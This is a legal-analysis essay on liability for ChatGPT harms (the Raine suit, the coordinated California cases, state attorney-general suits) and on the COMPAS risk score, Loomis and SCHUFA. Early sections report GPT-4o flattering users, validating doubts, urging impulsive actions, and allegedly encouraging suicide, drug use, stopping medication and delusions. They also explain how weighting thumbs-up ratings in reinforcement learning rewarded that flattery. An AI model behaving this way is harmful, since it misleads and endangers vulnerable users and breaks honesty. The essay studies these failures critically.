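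Neither approach is obviously safer, because a chatbot that refuses may leave someone alone at the worst moment, and one that keeps talking may make things worse over hundreds of messages. OpenAI decided to give the first risk more weight than it had before, which was a deliberate and public shift in moral stance. Its general explanation for the February revision, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), was that it wanted to reinforce customisability, transparency and intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails against real harm.

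It is harder to say how far the rules shaped what ChatGPT did. OpenAI intended the 2024 draft to guide the researchers and data labellers who produce training examples, but stated in the draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from documents it had used. A plaintiff who relies on a change in the rules therefore has to show that the change affected the model.

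### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, two months after the February revision, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, breaking one of the company's written rules. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

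OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer scores 0.7 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.4 + 0.5w. Once w passes 3/7, or about 43%, the flattering answer scores higher, even if nobody asked for flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

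OpenAI's tests missed the shift towards flattery for reasons that would apply to many other systems. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked flattery. The small number of users who tried the new version liked it, as one would expect of a model trained partly on what users like. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and user tests and launched it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote a week later. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected a fairly subtle change. The shift towards flattery was therefore drift, even though the update was deliberate.

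Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's own Model Spec, which has a section on flattery. In court, his point helps to show that OpenAI did not control its product. But it also shows that the Spec is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaved on a given day, and the best-known of the lawsuits relies heavily on the Spec's text.

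### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before the flattering update came out, so it cannot have contributed. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to their complaint, as reported by Fortune (2025), he mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

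In October 2025 the parents amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice removed safeguards, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep users engaged. Their lawyers' summary, *News Alert* (2025), describes this as a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The change matters because California allows punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, only for malice, oppression or fraud, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

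The published rules support part of the allegation. OpenAI did replace refusal with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 it did place the ban on encouraging self-harm under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. But the lawyers also say that staying engaged became the primary directive and the ban a secondary one, whereas the published rules gave the ban priority. In 2024, developers and users could override the default of staying in the conversation but not the ban. The February 2025 version gave the ban the highest authority in the document and the mental-health guidance a lower one. The lawyers also argue that the word "imminent" allowed ChatGPT to discuss suicide freely as long as death was not immediate, but that word appears in a separate duty to step in when someone is in danger. The ban has no such condition. A jury could still find that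 the two instructions conflicted in practice, as the family's lawyer Jay Edelson argued to TIME. The published rules cannot show whether OpenAI made these changes to increase engagement, so that claim needs internal evidence.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It said he had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It attributed any harm to his misuse of the product. It also relied on its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18, forbid using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures, and warn users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth.

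The terms of use are probably the weakest of these defences. California lets minors void most contracts they sign. Misuse is a complete defence there only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it tests its models on questions about suicide. The causation argument is more serious.

### Twelve cases and a federal ruling

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February, grouped twelve of the lawsuits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, and the order does not decide the merits. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines, whose case was the oldest of the twelve, opposed it. Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases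 Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original motion concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

The plaintiffs' lawyers argued for coordination partly on the ground that all eight cases involved the same product "and even version". That is doubtful, because OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. The trial judge will probably have to ask which update each person was using, as a court would ask which batch of a drug a patient took.

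Some of the lawsuits centre on a change in ChatGPT's behaviour. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs and warned him of the risks, but began advising him after GPT-4o arrived in 2024. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available. If Nelson's saved conversations support this allegation, his parents can compare how ChatGPT responded to the same person before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect because he may have asked differently the second time.

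The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her medication. They point out that the Model Spec makes copyright a firmer limit than medical advice, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains. They argue that OpenAI knew how to write a hard limit and chose not to write one for medical advice.

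Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit under the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court step aside when a similar case is pending in state court. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned, as quoted by Legal Newsline, that whether the model encouraged delusions and harm to others in a way that caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused his. The ruling allows both suits to proceed at the same time but does not decide any product liability questions.

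Courts have moved much faster on narrow requests. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep her ex-boyfriend, whom she accused of stalking her, off ChatGPT. Within days, his account was to stay blocked and OpenAI had to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

### Product or service

Strict product liability covers products but generally not services. In the coordinated cases, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", and The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that this description will be decisive if a court accepts it.

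The leading ruling comes from a case against another chatbot company, Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of her claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The National Law Review reports that she found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the question stayed open. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, and the parties settled before Garcia had to prove them.

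In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl had already ruled the other way on a related question, rejecting strict product liability claims against social media companies but letting a negligence claim go forward. Neither ruling binds the judge in the ChatGPT cases, but Kuhl's suggests that the National Law Review overstates the stakes. If ChatGPT is a service, the families lose the strict liability claim, which is easier to prove, but they can still argue that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI's admission that it overrode its own testers would be useful evidence of that, at least for people who used the April update.

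### Showing a defect in a learned system

AI companies can argue that traditional defect analysis does not fit ChatGPT, because nobody can identify the line of code that produced a given sentence the way a plaintiff can identify a ladder rung that was too thin.

California law is fairly accommodating to plaintiffs in these cases. Under the state supreme court's 1978 decision in Barker v. Lull Engineering, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. The plaintiff has to identify the design but does not have to explain the mechanism inside the model. The plaintiffs in JCCP 5431 name choices that people made: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, and a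 tendency to prolong conversations.

In many other states the plaintiff also has to show a reasonable alternative design, and changes between versions help with this. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it restored a less flattering model in about a day, so an alternative to that update plainly existed. An alternative to GPT-4o as a whole is easier to dispute, because an older model that refused more often might have failed other users. Researchers outside the company can at least measure such differences, as Kirgis and colleagues did with ChatGPT-5.

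Courts differ on whether a jury may hear about later improvements. American evidence law usually bars a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove fault, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. California's supreme court held in 1974, in Ault v. International Harvester, that this bar does not apply to strict liability claims. The federal rule covers defect claims, though a plaintiff may use the repair to show that a safer design was feasible if the maker disputes it. Juries in the two Soelberg suits could therefore hear different evidence about the same model. A company that updates its model every few weeks also makes many repairs whose use as evidence can be disputed.

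A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Nelson's lawyers cite it in their complaint. The law closes part of the responsibility gap but leaves other defences available, including those based on causation and foreseeability. A court may also have to decide whether it applies to a death in 2025.

### Warnings

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker knew or could have known of a risk and did not adequately warn users. OpenAI's post about the update appeared three weeks after Adam Raine died, so it could not have warned him or his parents. But the post mentions "discussions about risks related to sycophancy in GPT‑4o for a while", and the Raines' lawyers will want to know when those discussions started, because that bears on what the company knew before his death.

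Warnings also become outdated when a product keeps changing. A notice at sign-up describes the model as it was that day, and OpenAI sent no notice before the April update. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to list known limitations with each one. A hospital that licenses a model would want the same promise in its contract.

The plaintiff must then show that a warning would have made a difference. That is easier to show when the user was a child, whose parents might have acted on the warning, than when the user was an adult living alone.

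In November 2026, OpenAI told a federal court hearing suits over a mass shooting in Canada that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to alert the authorities to a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). It also has some precedent on its side in the suicide cases, since in Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988) the California Supreme Court declined to make church counsellors legally responsible for preventing a suicide. But the families mainly complain that ChatGPT made things worse, and having no duty to rescue people does not excuse harming them.

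### Causation

Causation is the hardest thing for the families to prove. Courts long treated suicide as the person's own act, so an earlier wrong did not count as its legal cause. In California, a defendant who was merely negligent is usually liable only if the wrong left the person unable to resist the impulse to suicide. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, that distress need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide, under the 1960 appeal decision in Tate v. Canonica. The Raines' new theory of intentional misconduct could therefore help with causation as well as damages, although intending to keep a user engaged is not the same as intending to distress him.

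Other plaintiffs make a similar argument from criminal law and face a similar obstacle. Four of the eight families in the original motion rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, so they will have to explain who at OpenAI acted deliberately.

The Raines cite usage figures as evidence that the February 2025 rule change mattered. Their lawyers say that Adam exchanged a few dozen chats a day with ChatGPT in January, of which 1.6% contained self-harm language, and 300 a day in April, of which 17% did. The number of such chats therefore rose from about one a day, or fewer, to about 51. This rise would be expected if the new rules had drawn him in, but also if he was becoming more ill and ChatGPT had not changed, as OpenAI will argue. His record alone cannot show which explanation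 is correct.

OpenAI probably has better evidence. If the February rules changed the model's behaviour, the proportion of replies that encouraged self-harm or failed to mention a crisis line should have changed at about that time across all users in crisis, not only for Adam. An expert could also rerun his messages on the model versions from before and after February, if OpenAI has kept both. Even if the difference were large, a jury would still have to judge whether he would have lived under the earlier rules, based on the conversations and what his family and doctors knew of him.

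### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else, so people who sue over a defamatory post generally have to sue whoever wrote it. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model composes the answers to users' questions. OpenAI could argue that the model draws on other people's writing and on the user's own prompts. In the social media cases, courts have already separated claims about other people's content, which the law bars, from claims about a platform's own design and warnings, which it may not bar. According to the National Law Review, a Section 230 defence is highly unlikely to succeed. No appeal court seems to have ruled on whether the law protects a chatbot's own words.

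The First Amendment defence is stronger. In Garcia, Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot produced. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Dupré reported in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*. Other judges may find her reluctance odd, since people plainly read chatbot output as language and learn from it.

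The evidence about changing rules could complicate both sides' arguments. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. The more thoroughly the Raines prove that OpenAI chose how ChatGPT would talk about suicide, the more its rules resemble an editor's decisions, which the Constitution protects. But if OpenAI says that nobody chose the harmful replies, it weakens the claim that they are anyone's speech. A court could avoid the problem by limiting the case to matters that look more like engineering than expression, such as the weight given to thumbs-up ratings or the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts.

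### Eight states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight complaints share lawyers and long passages of text. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also object to its collection of children's data, and they cite ChatGPT's flattery as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. They use several of the private cases as examples.

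State consumer protection suits avoid many of the difficulties in the families' cases. Consumer protection laws concern what a company tells its customers, so a state can argue deception without first proving that ChatGPT is a product. Section 230 does not cover a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. A state also does not normally have to prove that the deception caused a particular person's death to collect civil penalties. It does have to identify statements that were specific enough to be false. "Safe" may be too vague, but a court can check a claim about how much testing a model received.

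The states also argue that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers a community at large, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They want penalties, damages, the profits made from young users who were harmed, and court orders changing how ChatGPT deals with young users. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for young users and would keep improving them.

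Those improvements affect the remedies. Some of the allegations may concern conduct from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections on suicide. OpenAI could still face penalties for what happened before then, but before issuing an order about future conduct, a judge will want to know whether the current version still does what the states complain of. The states argue that new safeguards do not prove the product is now safe, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. To settle this, the court would need tests of the version in use at the time of the hearing, which OpenAI may have replaced by the time the judge rules.

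## The COMPAS risk score and the question of who decides

COMPAS is a risk score that American courts, jails and corrections departments use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. It is far simpler than ChatGPT and does not learn from the people it scores. Its moral behaviour can still change, because officials can change the group with which it compares defendants, and because the defendants change. A judge also decides the sentence after seeing a COMPAS score, whereas ChatGPT's answers went directly to its users. Anyone who challenges such a sentence therefore has to establish how much the score influenced the judge's decision.

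### From answers to a score

Northpointe (now Equivant) designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. Hundreds of US jurisdictions use it, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft study for a New Mexico jail. Staff answer 137 questions using the person's criminal file and an interview, and COMPAS combines the answers into 43 scales. The scale for violent reoffending uses a person's history of violence, record of non-compliance, problems with work and education, current age, and age at first arrest. Northpointe has published the inputs to each scale but keeps the weights secret.

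For each scale, the software converts the person's total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the totals of earlier offenders, known as the norm group. A score of 8 means the person's total is higher than about 70% of that group's, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, though each jurisdiction can change the cut-offs.

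Scores from the same questionnaire are used for different decisions. Broward County in Florida has used them mainly to decide who goes free before trial. Wisconsin attaches them to the reports that judges read before sentencing. The New Mexico jail uses them to assign prisoners to minimum, medium or maximum security. A cut-off score that suits one of these decisions may not suit another, since years in prison do far more harm than placement in a stricter wing.

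A rank also depends on who else is in the group. *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a notice from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, describes a change of norm group. Wisconsin had compared its offenders with people from six other states. From 25 January 2016 it compared them with Wisconsin offenders only, using 76,776 earlier assessments for the main version. Suppose a man's total is higher than 72% of the old group's totals but only 68% of the new group's. He would have scored 8, or high risk, on 24 January and 7, or medium, two days later, with the same answers and the same software. The department had good reasons for the change, since experts recommend local comparison groups, and it expected only slight differences. But it did not rescore anyone already assessed, and it reserved the right to adjust the cut-offs later. The department, as deployer, chose and announced the change,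 and Northpointe did not have to change the formula.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a person as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, and treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table is calculated from its counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

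| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, scored as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored as higher risk, did not reoffend | 37% | 41% |
| Of those scored as low risk, reoffended | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica stressed the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher risk, while white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to be labelled low risk. Black defendants were also 45% more likely to get a higher score after controlling for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex.

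Northpointe reanalysed the data and rejected the finding of bias in Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Its case rests on the last two rows. A judge who sees a higher-risk label wants to know how often such labels are right, and they were right for 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes the company's summary that a given score "translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race". COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. Given two random defendants, it scored the riskier one higher about 62% of the time, which is not very accurate for either group.

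The data have flaws. ProPublica matched people by name and date of birth, and got about 4% of a random sample wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a more serious error, which is that the two-year files contained too many reoffenders. That inflates the first row and makes higher-risk labels look more reliable than they were. It should hardly affect the second and third rows, because each covers only people who did not reoffend or only people who did. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction, and the disagreement remains.

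### Why both can be right

The two sides used different measures, which are related algebraically. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders the score flags as higher risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In a group of N people, the score correctly flags TPR × p × N. These people make up a fraction PPV of everyone flagged, so the number flagged wrongly is TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing that by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p) × N, gives

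FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a risk score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.7 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 350 of them and, since 60% of its flags are correct, about 233 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 210 of them and 140 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of 20%. Flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

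If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score cannot have the same positive predictive value, true positive rate and false positive rate in both, however it is designed. Someone has to choose which of these to equalise, and that is a moral choice.

The argument for Northpointe's choice is that it lets a judge apply one threshold to everyone. As the triage arithmetic showed, a threshold sets how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case, so a single threshold makes the same trade-off for defendants of every race. The false positive rate can also fall without anyone being better off. If police began arresting large numbers of harmless Black people, COMPAS would correctly give most of them low scores, which would lower the Black false positive rate. *Fairness in machine learning* argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness at all.

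On the other side, a mistaken high-risk flag harms the defendant who would have stayed out of trouble, and the false positive rate measures how often such defendants are flagged. The flag's average reliability doesn't help him. Because the base rate p counts arrests, not crimes, a score with equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups still carries differences in policing into the bail hearing.

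A court that wanted equal false positive rates could raise the threshold for the first group. Suppose the higher threshold cuts the group's false positive rate to 20% and its true positive rate to 45%. About 133 people who would not have reoffended would no longer be flagged, but neither would 125 people who would have reoffended. The court would then treat people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group. If the group is a race, an American court would have great difficulty justifying this under the Constitution. This may be why the dispute has influenced the statistics literature more than the thresholds themselves.

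The same formula shows how a score's fairness can change over time. If reoffending in the second group rises from 30% to 40% while PPV and TPR stay the same, that group's false positive rate rises from 20% to 31%. In practice the PPV usually changes as well. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates this effect for the COMPAS violence score, which is 4.3 times as likely to flag people who go on to commit violence as people who do not. In Broward County's data, where 17.3% did, the PPV is 47%. In a court where 5% are rearrested for violence, which is closer to the usual rate before trial, it would be 18%. That court would detain five or six people for each offence it prevented, instead of about two. The projection assumes that the factor of 4.3 holds in the new court, which is if anything optimistic, since such tools tend to predict less well in new places.

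### State v. Loomis

The leading American ruling on these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS bar charts that put him at high risk on all three scales. The trial judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

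Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. He also said he had a right to an individualized sentence, whereas COMPAS describes groups, and he objected that the score takes sex into account.

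On the trade secret, the court replied that Loomis could read the 21 questions and answers in his report, correct any errors, and argue that other facts made the score misleading. He had also seen everything the judge saw. This is true, but it covers only the inputs. Loomis could dispute the report's count of twelve earlier arrests, but he could not find out how much the twelfth arrest affected his score, or whether the formula worked for people like him. The judge could not find out either, so the equal access that the court relied on left them both without this information. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers, yet had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

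Because the formula was secret, even the dispute over how it used sex was hard to settle. Loomis thought it might treat being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men. The court did not need to decide, because it held that using sex makes the predictions more accurate and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on sex. ProPublica's data support the point about accuracy. Broward County did not use Northpointe's separate version for women, and 47.5% of women rated high risk there reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men.

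The court agreed that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups but cannot pick out a high-risk individual. It concluded that letting the score determine a sentence would raise due process problems, but that a judge could consider the score alongside other factors. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and had said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score.

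This makes the judge's account of his own reasoning decisive, and few judges would tell a reviewing court that the score had determined a sentence. There is little point in showing judges a score that never alters a sentence, but if it does alter one, the judge may have relied on it too much. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and a defendant can hardly test whether a judge has kept to that distinction.

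### The written cautions

The court did set limits. Judges may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can safely live in the community. A presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors.
- The scores rest on group data and identify groups of high-risk offenders, not individuals.
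- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders as high risk too often.
- The comparison group is a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and officials must constantly monitor and re-norm such tools as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The fourth caution is an early example of a court recognising that a score can go out of date without anyone altering it. The court added that jurisdictions using such tools must be able to maintain them. But it put this in a warning to judges, and set no timetable for the corrections department and no consequence if the monitoring lapsed. The only protection for a defendant sentenced on an outdated score is therefore a written warning to the judge that the score might be outdated.

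The caution was also partly out of date when the court issued it on 13 July 2016, because Wisconsin had switched to its own norm groups for new assessments nearly six months earlier. The court was still right that the state had not validated the tool. Re-norming changes which offenders a person is ranked against, while validation checks whether people with high ranks reoffend more often. The court sensibly expected courts to update the cautions as new data arrived, but they can do this only if someone tells them that the tool has changed.

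The monitoring the court had in mind does happen elsewhere, but slowly. The New Mexico jail validated COMPAS in 2020. It later commissioned Severson's study because felony bookings had since grown as a share of the total, detention policy had changed and the pandemic had disrupted operations. The study covers 40,170 bookings from 2021 to 2024. A change in 2021 in how well the score worked could therefore have gone unmeasured until January 2026.

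Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The Court sought the federal government's views and then declined in June 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling binds only Wisconsin courts.

### What judges do with a score

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, doubted that the Wisconsin warnings would make judges properly sceptical. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who decided whether to grant bail in fifty real cases. People who read them changed their estimates of how likely the defendants were to reoffend, and how confident they felt, but made the same bail decisions. Plainer wording did not help. Strong graphical warnings, combined with feedback and payment for correct answers, made people follow the score less, but people tended to ignore it when it was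 closer to the truth. The participants were lay people, and a judge who reads such warnings every week might react differently, though it is hard to see why a judge would react more strongly.

Evidence from real courts concerns the scores themselves, and much of it comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simpler score that uses age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes. The PSA's scoring rule is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction uses its own framework to turn the scores into a recommendation. The framework reflects local resources and values, so it contains much of the system's moral stance.

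Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that showed a judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some cases but not others. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it. The rate of misclassification, such as demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved, did not change. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, mostly because the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions.

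Utah judges, who decided bail from paper files without a hearing, were often harsher than the PSA recommended. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that seeing the PSA made these judges slightly more lenient. They demanded cash bail when the PSA recommended release in 46.1% of all cases if they had seen it and 52.7% if they had not. Among only the cases where the PSA recommended release, they demanded cash bail in 72% if they had seen it and 80% if they had not.

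Albright separated the effect of recommendations from the effect of risk scores. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, the risk predictions given to bail judges stayed the same, but the recommendations attached to them changed, and so did the judges' decisions. An auditor who tested only the predictions would have missed this shift.

At sentencing, judges seem to bring in aims that the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to risk scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, with no detectable gain in public safety or drop in imprisonment. For example, young defendants get high scores because young people reoffend more, but judges were lenient with them because they see youth as reducing blame. *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands* (Bahl, Topaz and colleagues)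 compared sentences in Broward County before and after the county adopted COMPAS. Judges locked up fewer people of both races, but the gap between the races widened because Black defendants had higher scores. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, though the false positive rates would lead one to expect this pattern.

Overriding a score is not necessarily good. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The Dane County result points the other way, but it involves a different court and a harsh local framework, so both findings can be true. None of these studies compares Wisconsin sentences before and after the court required its cautions. The available evidence suggests that a written warning has less effect than the recommendation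 printed next to it.

### Suing the maker of a score

Loomis asked only for a new sentence. Someone seeking compensation in the United States has almost nobody to sue, because judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia also rejected a claim against the foundation behind the PSA. A man had been shot dead, and prosecutors charged a defendant whom a New Jersey court had released days earlier after consulting the score. The victim's mother sued the foundation under the state's product liability law. The court held that the PSA was not a product, because it was neither a physical object nor sold commercially, and because its recommendations were information of a kind that product liability does not cover. COMPAS is sold commercially, so a claimant could distinguish it on that ground, but the court's reasoning about information would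 still be an obstacle. The ruling sets no precedent for other courts.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

European law starts from data protection. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

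For years the word "solely" seemed to make this easy to avoid, because an organisation could have an employee sign off on whatever the computer produced. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed the problem on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

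The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

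Loomis was in much the same position as the loan applicant in SCHUFA, with the judge in the place of the bank and Northpointe in the place of SCHUFA. The Wisconsin court asked whether the judge had other reasons for the sentence, accepted his statement that he did, and did not consider Northpointe's role. Under the SCHUFA test, the duties fall on whoever calculated the score if its recipient usually follows it in practice. This is a much better way to find out who decides, because a pattern across thousands of decisions is harder to misrepresent than one judge's explanation.

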